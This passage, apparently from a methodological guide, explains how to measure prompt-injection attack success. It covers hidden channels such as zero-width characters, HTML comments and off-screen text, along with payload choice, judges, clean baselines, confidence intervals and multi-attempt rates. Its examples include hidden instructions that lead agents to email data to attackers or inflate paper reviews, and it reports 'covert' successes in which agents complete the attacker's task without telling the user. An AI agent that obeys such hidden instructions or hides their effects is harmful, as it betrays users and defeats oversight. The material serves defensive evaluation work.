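Graves's comparison of mild and forceful instructions also varied the decoding hints. Claude Sonnet 4 complied 43.7% of the time with the mild instruction and 59.6% with the forceful one, and Graves suggests that the commanding tone may have made it more obedient. But the forceful instruction always came with full decoding rules, while the mild one appeared at all three hint levels, including none. The published averages are consistent with pooling all three levels, so the extra hints alone could explain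 the rise. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 complied less often with the forceful instruction despite the extra hints, which is stronger evidence that they resist forceful wording. A matched comparison would use only the runs with full decoding rules.

### Why "zero-width" can mean 1.1% or 23.2%

In OpenRAG-Soc, payloads in the zero-width channel succeeded 23.2% of the time without added defences. The models were smaller and older than most of those Graves tested, and Guo and Wei mention no decoding tool or hints. If both tests had used the same encoding, it would be strange for the success rate on these weaker models to be about 20 times the highest rate Graves found without such help.

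Guo and Wei do not say how they built the channel. They group zero-width characters with lookalike letters, which suggests that the payload may have been readable text with invisible characters scattered through it. A model could follow such text without decoding anything. A person might also be able to read it on the page, in which case the channel would hide the payload from a keyword filter but not from the user.

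However, this explanation fits badly with another of their results. Unicode normalisation, which removes the zero-width characters, cut the success rate to 7.8%. Success should not have fallen so far if the payload was readable text with invisible characters added, because removing them would have left an ordinary instruction. The drop fits better if the invisible characters encoded the whole payload, since normalisation would have deleted it, but small models would then have had to decode it unaided. The channel may have mixed constructions, but only the files or the code that generated them could settle this.

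The tests differ in other ways too. One hid an answer to a trivia question in the user's message and required the model to give only that answer. The other hid instructions in web pages and used an automatic judge to decide whether the model had followed them. The two rates therefore neither contradict nor confirm each other. Two studies can both call a channel "zero-width" and still test different channels. To count as the same channel, the files should be constructed the same way and the parsers should return the same kind of text.

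### One payload, the average or the best?

Even a perfectly matched experiment can support three different rankings of the channels, depending on what "best" means. A tester may mean the channel with the highest success rate for one fixed payload, the highest average success rate over a stated set of payloads, or the highest success rate for the best payload an attacker can find for each channel with equal effort.

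Suppose a team tests four payloads in three web-page channels, with everything else matched. The invented success rates are percentages.

| Channel | Payload 1 | Payload 2 | Payload 3 | Payload 4 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | **20** | 10 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 20 |
| Alt text | 15 | 18 | 19 | 16 | **17** | 19 |
| Off-screen text | 5 | 2 | 3 | 38 | 12 | **38** |

Three measures, each valid for a different question, put different channels first. Comments do best with payload 1, alt text has the highest average, and off-screen text has the best single result.

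Testing every channel with the same payload gives the clearest evidence of why their success rates differ. If the payload succeeds 20% of the time in comments and 5% in off-screen text, the team can follow both through the parser and find where the difference arises. This suits a developer who wants to see the effect of a change to the HTML cleaner. But payload 1 may happen to suit comments, as the other columns suggest.

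The average is a better summary when attackers use many different wordings and a defender wants to know the overall risk from a channel. Ying and colleagues' channel rates are averages of this kind. An average depends on which payloads are in the set and how they are weighted. If the invented team added three more payloads similar to payload 4, off-screen text would probably have the highest average. Researchers should therefore fix the set before the test and publish it with the results, and ideally the set would resemble what real attackers write.

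Each channel's best result matters more than its average when the attacker is determined, because such an attacker has no reason to keep using payloads that fail. A defender who looked only at the averages in the table would give off-screen text the lowest priority, even though one payload succeeds through it 38% of the time. Comparing best results is fair only if each channel gets the same testing effort, such as the same number of payloads and test runs. Otherwise, a channel could rank first because the team spent a week improving its payloads and an afternoon on the others. The team also has to rerun each channel's best payload on new pages, since the highest of several measured rates is likely to be partly luck.

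The number of payloads an attacker can test can also change how the channels rank. An attacker who picks one of the four payloads at random can expect the average success rate, so alt text is the best choice at 17%. An attacker who tests two random payloads and keeps the better one can expect about 21% with off-screen text, 18% with alt text and 16% with comments. If the attacker tests all four, off-screen text's lead grows to 18 points. A claim about which channel is most dangerous therefore needs to include how many payloads the attacker can test.

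Cisco found a similar reversal between models in a test of direct attacks. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that single-message attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 3.6% against Claude Opus 4.6. When the attacker could continue the conversation and adjust to the replies, the rates were 24.7% and 16.2%, making GPT-5.4 the more vulnerable model. These results show that a ranking based on one fixed attempt may not hold for a more persistent attacker, though the test didn't involve hidden channels.

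A team can serve all three purposes by publishing the success rate and number of runs for every combination of payload and channel. Readers can then look at a single payload, calculate an average with their own weights, or see which payload did best in each channel. If the team also improved some payloads during the test, it should report those results separately, with the number of attempts it made in each channel.

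## What counts as a success, and who decides?

Suppose the tomato summariser can also send email, and the hidden comment contains an instruction to send the summary to an address the tester controls. The agent might never receive the comment, or it might warn the user about it. It might send the email to the wrong address, or to the right one without telling the user. Before the runs begin, the tester has to decide which of these outcomes count as successes, because the same runs can give very different success rates depending on what is counted.

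### A scale of outcomes

| Outcome | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The payload reached the model | The comment is in the model's input | The logged input |
| The model quoted the payload | The summary mentions a hidden request to send email | The final answer |
| The payload changed the answer | The summary includes a word that only the comment asked for | The final answer, compared with clean runs |
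| The agent triggered a sink | It called the email tool | The recording stand-in for the tool |
| The agent used the right arguments | The email went to the tester's address | The recorded arguments |
| The user saw no sign of the attack | The final answer covers only tomatoes | The final answer |

A run doesn't have to pass through these outcomes in order. For example, an agent can send the email without quoting the comment. Recording each outcome as a separate yes or no is therefore better than giving each run a single score.

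In the DeepSeek Harness test, Ying and colleagues used a rule-based judge to grade each run's level of success. If the objective was an action, full success required a sink call with the expected arguments, and a call with a wrong critical argument, such as the recipient, was a partial success. If the objective was only to print a canary, full success required a short answer consisting mostly of the canary. An answer that quoted or discussed the canary was at most a partial success.

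By these rules, 5.6% of the 14,560 runs were full successes and 2.0% were partial. In another 21.6%, the payload reached the model but the judge found neither a success nor a refusal, and 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal. The success rate is therefore 5.6%, or 7.6% if partial successes count. Counting every run in which the payload reached the model would give at least 29%, but that would measure how often payloads get through rather than how often attacks succeed.

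The type of objective made a larger difference. The language-model judge rated 35.7% of canary runs and 2.5% of action runs as full successes. Canaries therefore account for about 446 of its 772 full successes, although they were the objective in fewer than one run in ten. If half the objectives had been canaries, the same agent would have had an overall success rate of about 19% instead of 5.3%.

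A canary test is useful for comparing channels because successes are common enough to show differences. It doesn't show how often the same channel would lead to an unwanted payment. A report on an agent should therefore give separate rates for canaries and actions, as Ying and colleagues recommend.

The success rate for actions also depends on how strictly success is defined. The agent made 641 sink calls in the whole test. If all of them came from the roughly 13,300 runs with action objectives, counting any sink call as a success would give a rate of about 4.8%, nearly twice the 2.5% for full success. Tests of text output show a similar gap. *Hiding in Plain Floats* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026) reports that the attacker's marker appeared in 68.5% of GPT-5.4's outputs, but only 50.5% met the stricter definition of success.

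### Rules and language models as judges

A rule-based judge checks for things that a program can match exactly, such as a canary or an email address. It gives the same verdict every time, so it is suitable for checking whether a software update has changed the success rate. A language-model judge reads the record of the run and decides whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. It can recognise a paraphrase that a rule would miss, but its verdicts are harder to reproduce.

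In the DeepSeek Harness test, the rule-based judge and the language-model judge found similar numbers of full successes, but the rules found 298 partial successes and the language model found 1,060. The language model's extra cases included quoted canaries, incomplete arguments and runs in which the agent changed its plan but never carried out the new one. The combined rate of full and partial successes was 7.6% with the rules and 12.6% with the language model.

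The rules and the language model can also disagree about particular attacks even when their totals are similar. For a group of payloads that obscured the instruction's text, the success rate in text mode was 13.6% according to the rules and 9.1% according to the language model. These payloads ranked second of 13 wordings by the rules and third by the language model. Ying and colleagues explain that a target word or a sink call can appear in a run even though the agent has not carried out the attacker's objective.

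The choice of judge also affects the comparison between text mode and file mode. File mode leads 6.2% to 5.1% under the rule-based judge, but only 5.4% to 5.2% under the language model. Ying and colleagues publish rates for individual channels only from the rule-based judge, so readers can't check whether the language model would also have put hidden Unicode first in file mode.

A language-model judge that reads the full record also reads the payload, which could influence its verdict. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found this weakness in a related task, where a language model had to say whether a text contained an injection. The model missed 71% of about 210 malicious texts, and 81% after Biswas added a sentence to each text telling the model that the content was safe. A judge that scores the results of attacks, rather than detecting them, could have the same weakness. One precaution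 is to show the judge only what it needs, such as the attacker's objective and the agent's final answer.

For tool calls, a rule that compares the recorded arguments with the expected ones is usually enough. Free text is harder to judge. A search for "quartz" can find every summary that contains the word, and a person or language model can then separate the summaries in which the model obeyed the request from those in which it warned about it.

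### Would the user know?

Two agents may both send the attacker's email, but only one may tell the user about it. The usual ASR counts both as successes. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, divide these successes into two groups. A success is *covert* if the agent's final answer gives no sign of the attacker's task, and *overt* if it reveals the task or its effects. The covert success rate (CSR) and overt success rate (OSR) are shares of all runs, so

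**ASR = CSR + OSR**

A payload is hidden if a person can't see it in the content before the agent acts, while a success is covert if the agent doesn't tell the user afterwards what it did. A hidden payload can therefore lead to an overt success, as when instructions in white text make the agent send an email and the agent reports sending it. With a hidden channel, that report may be the user's only chance to learn of the attack.

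Lee and colleagues tested four older models on 949 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks from AgentDojo. On LLaMA-3.3-70B, an existing attack that imitates turns of a conversation had an ASR of 32.14% but a CSR of 2.63%. Their own attack, which they designed to go unreported, had almost the same ASR, 32.46%, but a CSR of 23.81%. So 8% of the first attack's successes were covert, compared with 73% of the second's.

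The two measures can also rank attacks in opposite orders. On a second benchmark, the conversation-imitating attack succeeded in 250 of 544 runs, but the agent revealed it every time. The other attack succeeded in 213 runs, and 161 of those were covert. The rankings of channels could also reverse if agents are more likely to mention instructions from some channels than from others.

To find out why some successes stay covert, Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful runs of existing attacks. The agent finished straight after the attacker's task in 71% of the overt successes, but went back to the user's task before finishing in 68% of the covert ones. They argue that the final answer tends to describe what the agent did last. If so, the point at which the agent reads the payload could affect the CSR. A channel that delivers the payload in the first of several documents leaves more of the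 user's task to do afterwards, and may look more covert for that reason alone.

The CSR can also reveal an effect of a defence that the ASR misses. On Qwen3-235B, a warning not to follow instructions in tool outputs left the ASR of the new attack almost unchanged, moving it from 55.43% to 56.90%. But the CSR fell from 36.04% to 20.97%, because the agent obeyed about as often but told the user more often. Telling the user after money has been sent is too late to prevent the loss, but it may help the user limit the damage.

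Deciding whether an answer reveals the attack requires reading it, so Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. To check its verdicts, they had people and a second model also label 500 of the successful runs. GPT-4o labelled 198 of these runs covert, the people 201 and the second model 214. The totals for each attack were also close. Because these figures are totals, disagreements on individual runs could have cancelled out.

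Lee and colleagues call an attack "overt" if the answer contains evidence of it, whether or not a user would recognise that evidence. In one of their examples, a user asks about a hotel in Paris, and the attacker wants the agent to recommend a different one. The agent begins its answer with that recommendation, so they label the attack overt because the user can see it, but the user might take it for ordinary advice. Measuring how often people notice an attack would require showing the answers to people who don't know that one has taken place.

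The classification also assumes that the user sees only the final answer. If an agent displays its tool calls as it works, the user could notice an email that the final answer doesn't mention. The tests also did not cover longer conversations, in which users might discover an attack later.

### Outcomes that happen without an attack

In *Publish to Perish*, GPT-4o gave 26 clean papers an average rating of 7.93 out of 10, although a conference had rejected all of them. In a preliminary test on two of these papers, a hidden request for a positive review raised one paper's average rating from 8.3 to 8.7 and left the other's at 8.0. A tester who counted every rating of 8 or more as a success would have credited the hidden request with many ratings that the model would have given without it.

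The threshold for success matters with stronger payloads too. When the hidden instruction was to give the highest possible scores, GPT-4o gave a 10 in about 80% of reviews and a 9 in the rest. When the instruction was to write a very positive review, GPT-4o gave a 9 in 97% of reviews. With a threshold of 9, both payloads succeed nearly every time. With a threshold of 10, the first succeeds in about 80% of reviews and the second in 3% at most.

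Other payloads in the same study were instructions to include a canary in the review, either the name of a mathematical theorem unrelated to the papers or Cyrillic letters in place of identical-looking Latin ones. Neither canary appeared in any clean review, so the payload almost certainly caused the theorem to appear in the 35% of payload reviews that contained it.

The outcome an attacker wants can sometimes occur without an attack, and the tester needs to know how often. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on long documents and also measured how often each outcome occurred with no attack. The objectives were a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 for a paper, a "qualified" verdict for a job applicant, an attacker's link in an email summary, and approval of a code change. The table shows the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as percentages. The simplest attack adds the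 instruction to the document with nothing to make it more persuasive.

| User task | No attack | Simplest attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a paper | 3 | 100 | 97 |
| Screen a job applicant | 7 | 100 | 93 |
| Summarise email | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Review code | 13 | 34 | 21 |

The payload raised the rates for code review and email summaries equally, by 21 points, so the attack column alone makes code review look more vulnerable than it is. Its rate there is 13 points higher because the model approved 13% of the code changes without an attack. The clean rate for email is zero because a summary would not contain the attacker's link by chance.

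Biswas subtracts the clean rate, which is how often signs of success appear without an injection, as a standard step. Two small Qwen models summarised documents with and without injections, and programs checked for signs of success such as an emoji or a summary in another language. A language model judged the types of attack that had no reliable sign. The clean rates were close to zero, so subtracting them makes little difference to the success rates of 41% and 43%.

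### When is subtraction valid?

If the clean and injected runs use the same documents, user task, model and judge, subtracting the clean rate from the injected rate gives the net change the payload caused. A clean rate from different documents doesn't isolate the payload's effect, because outcomes on those documents might be better or worse even without a payload.

The net change can differ from the share of runs in which the payload worked. Suppose a model approves 13 of 100 clean code changes and 34 of the same 100 with a payload. The payload may have produced 21 new approvals and prevented none. It may instead have produced 31 new approvals and turned 10 of the original approvals into rejections because it looked suspicious. The net change is 21 percentage points in both cases. A tester can look for the second pattern by comparing the two verdicts on each code change, but needs repeated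 clean runs to see how often verdicts change by chance.

If the payload never prevents an approval, another calculation can help compare tasks with different clean rates. Call the clean rate *c* and the rate with the payload *p*. The payload can produce a new approval only in the 1 − *c* of cases that the model would otherwise have rejected, so the share of those cases that it changes is

**(*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)**

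For code review this is 21 ÷ 87, or about 24%, compared with 21% for email. The difference in percentage points measures how much the attack adds to the total, while the ratio measures how often the attack works in cases where there is something for it to change.

Subtracting the clean rate cannot remove an error that occurs only when a payload is present, such as counting a warning about the request for "quartz" as a success. Clean pages have no request to warn about, so this error does not raise the clean rate. Someone has to check the judge's verdicts on runs with payloads to find these false successes.

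### How much can judge errors change the rate?

Guo and Wei made such a check for OpenRAG-Soc, their test of five web-page channels. Their automatic judge combines pattern matching with a small classifier. They compared its verdicts with labels from human raters and give these counts as representative:

| | People: model followed the instruction | People: model did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: followed** | 498 | 43 |
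| **Judge: did not follow** | 62 | 797 |

The counts add up to 1,400, although the paper says the sample had 1,200 answers. The counts reproduce the paper's reported precision, recall and agreement, so the stated total may be wrong.

According to the human labels, the model followed the instruction in 560 of the 1,400 answers, a true rate of 40.0%. The judge counted 541, or 38.6%. Its *precision* is the share of its reported successes that were real, 498 ÷ 541 or 92.1%. Its *recall* is the share of real successes that it found, 498 ÷ 560 or 88.9%. The true rate can be recovered from the judge's rate in two steps. Multiplying by precision removes the false successes, and dividing by recall adds back the missed ones:

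**38.6% × 0.921 ÷ 0.889 = 40.0%**

The formula printed in the paper divides by both precision and recall, which gives about 47%. Dividing by precision raises the rate, but correcting for false successes should lower it. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, because Guo and Wei report that the correction changed their main reductions by at most 0.6 points. Their combined defences lowered the average ASR from 24.9% to 4.7%, a drop of 20.2 points. If they mean this kind of reduction, the printed formula would change it by about 4.5 points and the correct one by about 0.7.

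Even the correct version of this formula is unreliable outside the audit, because precision depends on how common real successes are. If only 1% of answers followed the instruction, the same judge would find most of them but also wrongly flag about 5% of the other 99%, so only about 15% of its reported successes would be real. A precision of 92% measured on a sample with 40% successes should not be applied to a defended system with very few.

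*Sensitivity* and *specificity* are safer because they don't depend directly on the success rate. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of unsuccessful runs that the judge correctly labels as unsuccessful, here 797 ÷ 840 or 94.9%. The remaining 5.1% is the false-positive rate. The judge's rate combines real successes that it found with failures that it wrongly flagged:

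**judge's rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate**

Solving for the true rate gives

**true rate = (judge's rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

The table applies this formula to some of Guo and Wei's results, using the error rates from their audit. All rates are percentages.

| Channel and defence | Judge's rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
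| Hidden spans, no added defence | 34.0 | 34.5 |
| ARIA labels, no added defence | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| Hidden spans, HTML cleaning | 12.3 | 8.6 |
| Hidden spans, all defences | 5.0 | 0 (the formula gives −0.1) |

The correction barely changes the highest rate but reduces the lowest to zero. A judge with a false-positive rate of 5.1% would report about 5% even if no attack had succeeded, so the 5.0% for hidden spans under all defences may be entirely judge error. The same applies to the other four channels, whose rates under all defences lie between 4.2% and 5.1%. A constant false-positive rate would also explain why the rates are so similar, but so would defences that worked equally well on every channel.

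Judge errors also make channels look more alike. With these error rates, the measured difference between two channels is only about 84% of the true difference. Correcting for the errors raises the lead of hidden spans over ARIA labels from the published 24.4 points to about 29 points. Hidden spans succeed 3.5 times as often as ARIA labels in the published results, and more than six times as often after correction.

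### Judge errors can differ between conditions

These corrections assume that the judge makes errors at the same rate in every channel and under every defence. The errors that Guo and Wei describe in a small sample give reasons to doubt this assumption. Of 14 false positives, ten were cautious comments about the instructions and four were answers containing only citations. HTML cleaning might reduce the first kind, because a model can't comment on a payload it never received. Attribution gating, which requires a citation in every sentence, might increase the second. In 13 of 20 missed successes, the model obeyed in paraphrased form over several sentences, so the judge could miss more successes with payloads that lead to long answers.

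Guo and Wei also have evidence that the judge produced fewer false positives in the defended systems than in the audit. They rescored part of their results using only human labels, and the average ASR moved by no more than 0.8 points. If nearly all the successes under full defences had been false, the average should have fallen by more than four points. But they don't say how many answers they rescored or how many came from each defence, so we can't rule out either explanation.

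A small, separate audit of each cell would settle the question. Suppose the judge marks 50 of 1,000 runs as successes for one channel under one defence. People who don't know the channel or the defence read all 50 and find that 10 are real. They also read a random 200 of the remaining 950 and find two successes that the judge missed, which suggests about 9.5 among the 950. The estimated true rate is then 19.5 in 1,000, or about 2%, instead of the judge's 5%. Reading 250 answers takes a few hours, and the estimate doesn't rely on error rates from another channel.

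## How many runs are needed, and how should uncertainty be reported?

Even with a perfect judge, a second test of the same channel would give a slightly different success rate. If 24 of 200 summaries contain "quartz" in one test, 19 or 30 might contain it in the next. A tester should report a range with the rate. The right range depends on whether it is meant to cover repeat tests on the same pages and payloads or tests on new ones.

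### Where the variation comes from

One source of variation is the model itself, which can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two hosted models at that setting. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The choice of payloads, user tasks and host documents is another source of variation, because a different set would give a different average success rate. The judge also adds variation if it can give different verdicts on the same output. A tester can estimate the size of each source separately by rerunning identical cases, rewording only the payload, replacing only the host document, or scoring the same outputs again.

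Rerunning identical cases reduces only the first kind of variation. Suppose a payload's success rate averages 10% across pages, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The table shows the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured rate typically falls from the average over all such pages.

| Pages | Runs per page | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 6.7 |
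| 20 | 10 | 200 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.1 |

With 20 pages, the error cannot fall below about 3.4 points, however many times the team repeats them. Extra runs show more precisely how the payload performs on those 20 pages, but the pages may be unusually easy or hard to attack. Testing 200 pages once each gives a better estimate than testing 20 pages 100 times each, and takes a tenth as many runs.

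### Intervals for two published rates

In the DeepSeek Harness test of 16 channels, hidden Unicode succeeded in 116 of 455 runs in file mode and none of 455 in text mode. The Wilson interval is a good choice of 95% confidence interval for such rates because, as Monteuuis and colleagues point out, it still works when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. For an observed rate *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

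**[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)**

For 116 successes in 455 runs, *p* is 25.5% and the interval is 21.7% to 29.7%. With no successes in 455 runs, the formula for the upper end simplifies to *z*² ÷ (*n* + *z*²), which is 3.84 ÷ 458.84, or about 0.8%. The simplest textbook interval, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would be 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 455 failures prove the attack can never work.

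Both Wilson intervals treat the 455 runs as independent. They were not, because they combined 35 objectives with 13 wordings.

### Runs that share an objective

Thirteen runs with the same objective provide less information than 13 runs with different objectives, because their results tend to be similar. For example, a model that readily prints a canary will probably do so for several of the 13 wordings, and if it never transfers money, all 13 runs with that objective will fail. Statisticians call a group of runs like this a cluster and measure how similar its results are with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if every run in a cluster has the same result.

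The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the measured rate. For clusters of *m* runs with correlation *ρ*, it is

**1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ***

With 13 runs per objective and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 12 × 0.2 = 3.4. The 455 runs then carry as much information as about 134 independent runs (455 ÷ 3.4). Using 134 in the Wilson formula widens the interval for file mode to 18.9%–33.5% and raises the upper end for text mode from 0.8% to 2.8%.

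A correlation of 0.2 is plausible for this test. Across all channels, the gap between canary objectives (35.7% success) and action objectives (2.5%) would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.17, and differences between individual actions would raise it. The correlation in a single channel could be higher or lower.

The runs also form clusters by wording, with 35 runs for each. Even a correlation of 0.05 within these clusters gives a design effect of 1 + 34 × 0.05 = 2.7. The design effect matters when predicting the rate for new wordings, because the sample then consists of only 13 wordings. It can be left out if the claim is only about those 13, since they can be treated as fixed.

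A team with the individual results can use a cluster bootstrap instead of assuming how correlated runs of the same objective are. A program draws 35 objectives at random from the original 35, allowing repeats, and keeps all 13 runs for each one it draws. It calculates the success rate, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates. The method fails when there are no successes, since every redrawn sample also has a rate of zero. In that case the team can use the Wilson interval with a stated design effect.

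### Comparing two channels on the same cases

Suppose a team uses a matched design to test the same 500 cases through channels A and B, and 30 succeed only through A and 12 only through B. McNemar's test uses only these 42 cases, because a case with the same result in both channels doesn't show which channel works better.

If the channels were equally effective, each of the 42 cases would be equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

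**(30 − 12)² ÷ (30 + 12) = 7.7**

which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.005. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives 0.008, so a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time between equal channels. The difference in success rates is 18 ÷ 500, or 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 6.1 points. A report should include this interval, since the *p*-value gives no indication of whether the difference is large enough to matter.

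Pairing can reveal a difference that separate samples would miss. Suppose another 40 cases succeed through both channels, so the rates are 14.0% for A and 10.4% for B. If the same rates came from a separate set of 500 cases for each channel, the *p*-value would be about 0.08, above the usual 5% threshold. With separate sets, one channel could get easier cases by chance, which adds variation that pairing removes.

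McNemar's test still assumes that the 500 cases are independent. If the team made them from 50 pages with ten payloads each, it should bootstrap whole pages and calculate the difference between channels in each resample.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Low success rates require large tests. Suppose a team wants to tell a 2% rate from a 4% rate, using separate cases for each channel. It chooses a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The number of runs per channel is approximately

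**(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140**

The same formula gives about 430 runs per channel to tell a 5% rate from a 10% rate, and 2,310 to tell 1% from 2%. With 455 independent runs per channel, there would be 80% power to tell a 2% rate from a higher one only if the higher rate were about 5.5% or more. Many of the channels in the DeepSeek Harness test had rates closer together than that, so their order in the table could easily change if the test were repeated.

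Pairing reduces the number of runs needed if the same cases tend to succeed through both channels. If half the cases that succeed through the 2% channel also succeed through the 4% channel, about 780 matched cases are enough. Clustering increases the number needed. With different objectives in each channel and a design effect of 3.4, the team would need about 3,880 runs per channel. Using the same objectives in both channels avoids much of that increase, since an easy objective then raises both rates.

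Sixteen channels form 120 pairs. If all 16 were equally effective and a team tested every pair at the 5% level, it would expect six false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 ÷ 120, or about 0.00042. At that threshold, distinguishing a 2% success rate from a 4% success rate takes about 2,770 runs per channel.

Hidden Unicode and skills had the two highest rates in file mode, with 116 and about 73 successes. If the runs were independent, the *p*-value for the difference would be about 0.00044, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00042. Holm's method also limits the chance of any false discovery to 5%, but is less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 ÷ 120, the next with 0.05 ÷ 119, and so on until a *p*-value exceeds its threshold. At least 27 other pairs of channels have smaller *p*-values, so the threshold for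 this pair is no lower than 0.05 ÷ 93, or 0.00054, and the difference is significant. Accounting for clustering could easily make it non-significant. A paired test would be better, but it requires the result of each case, and the published tables contain only totals.

A team can use a less strict correction if it chooses its comparisons in advance. Comparing 15 hidden channels with one visible control takes 15 tests, which gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. If the team looks at all 120 pairs, it has to correct for 120 tests, even if it reports only the largest gap.

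### One attempt and several attempts

A one-attempt rate is the average chance that a single try succeeds. A *k*-attempt rate is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports both rates for a benchmark that Anthropic built with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes, and other developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked against several models. Against Opus 5 without added safeguards, the attack success rate was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15.

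If every attempt had the same independent 0.2% chance of success, the rate for 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even a true one-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

This is probably because the chance of success varies between cases. Repeated attempts add no successes in cases where the attack never works. In a vulnerable case, several of the 15 attempts may succeed, but the case counts only once. For example, suppose 3.3% of cases have a 6.1% chance per attempt and the rest have none. The one-attempt rate is then 0.033 × 0.061, or 0.2%, and the 15-attempt rate is 0.033 × (1 − 0.939¹⁵), or 2.0%. Many other patterns would also fit the two figures. Anthropic doesn't explain how it drew the 15 attempts, and 15 different attacks on one scenario are not equivalent to one attack repeated 15 times.

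The 0.2% may also be based on very few successes. If Anthropic tried each of the 1,130 attacks once, only two or three succeeded. Two successes in 1,130 would have a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.6%, before allowing for clustering by scenario.

Other published results show the same pattern, often with a larger gap. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives them for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards. The other rows come from the Opus 5 card. The last column shows the rate expected if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. All rates are percentages.

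| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported rate | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 15 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 15 | 20.0 | 37.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 63 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8 | 200 | 78.6 | Almost 100 |

A tester therefore has to measure a *k*-attempt rate, because it can't be calculated from a one-attempt rate. The number of attempts also affects comparisons between models. A single attempt was about 15 times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5, but with 15 attempts the ratio fell to ten. Anthropic tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards that Opus 5 did not have in this test, so neither ratio compares the models alone.

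Successful attacks can be concentrated in a single scenario. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with extended thinking against an adaptive attacker in 14 computer-use scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, we would expect about nine of the 14 scenarios to have at least one success.

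The 2,800 attempts give a precise attack success rate for those scenarios but are little evidence about new ones. The attacker broke 1 of 14 scenarios, so the 95% interval for the share it would break among similar scenarios is about 1% to 31%. Counting attempts and counting scenarios can produce opposite rankings. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher attempt-level attack success rate with extended thinking than without it (7.14% against 6.21%), but the attacker broke fewer scenarios when extended thinking was on (seven against nine).

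Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, but adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mainly in graphical computer use. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 can answer instead when a safety classifier blocks a request, so the rates describe a system with two models and are not directly comparable with the rates for Opus 5 alone.

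### When two rates measure different things

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when researchers can draw conclusions from comparing two attack success rates. It distinguishes the estimate, or measured rate, from the estimand, the quantity that rate is meant to estimate. A fair comparison needs comparable estimands and accurate measurements of both. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in an estimate, but it can't correct a comparison between different estimands.

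Chouldechova and colleagues take their examples from jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model comply with a harmful request. One earlier study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The researchers generated one response per request for the rival but 392 for their own method, using a scoring model to pick the most promising. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would produce at least one success about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the two reported rates therefore can't be used to tell which method works better, and they suggest giving the rival 392 tries as well.

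They then repeated part of that study with two Llama 2 models, 100 harmful requests and 49 settings for how randomly the model picks its words. For each setting, they compared the success rate for a single response with the rate for at least one success in 49 responses. The single-response rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where word choice is most random, while the 49-response rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The average barely changed, but many of the requests with a small chance succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

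The same could happen with hidden channels. Comments and alt text might both have a one-attempt success rate of 5%, but comments might succeed every time on a few pages, while alt text succeeds occasionally on many. Alt text would then look much more dangerous over repeated attempts.

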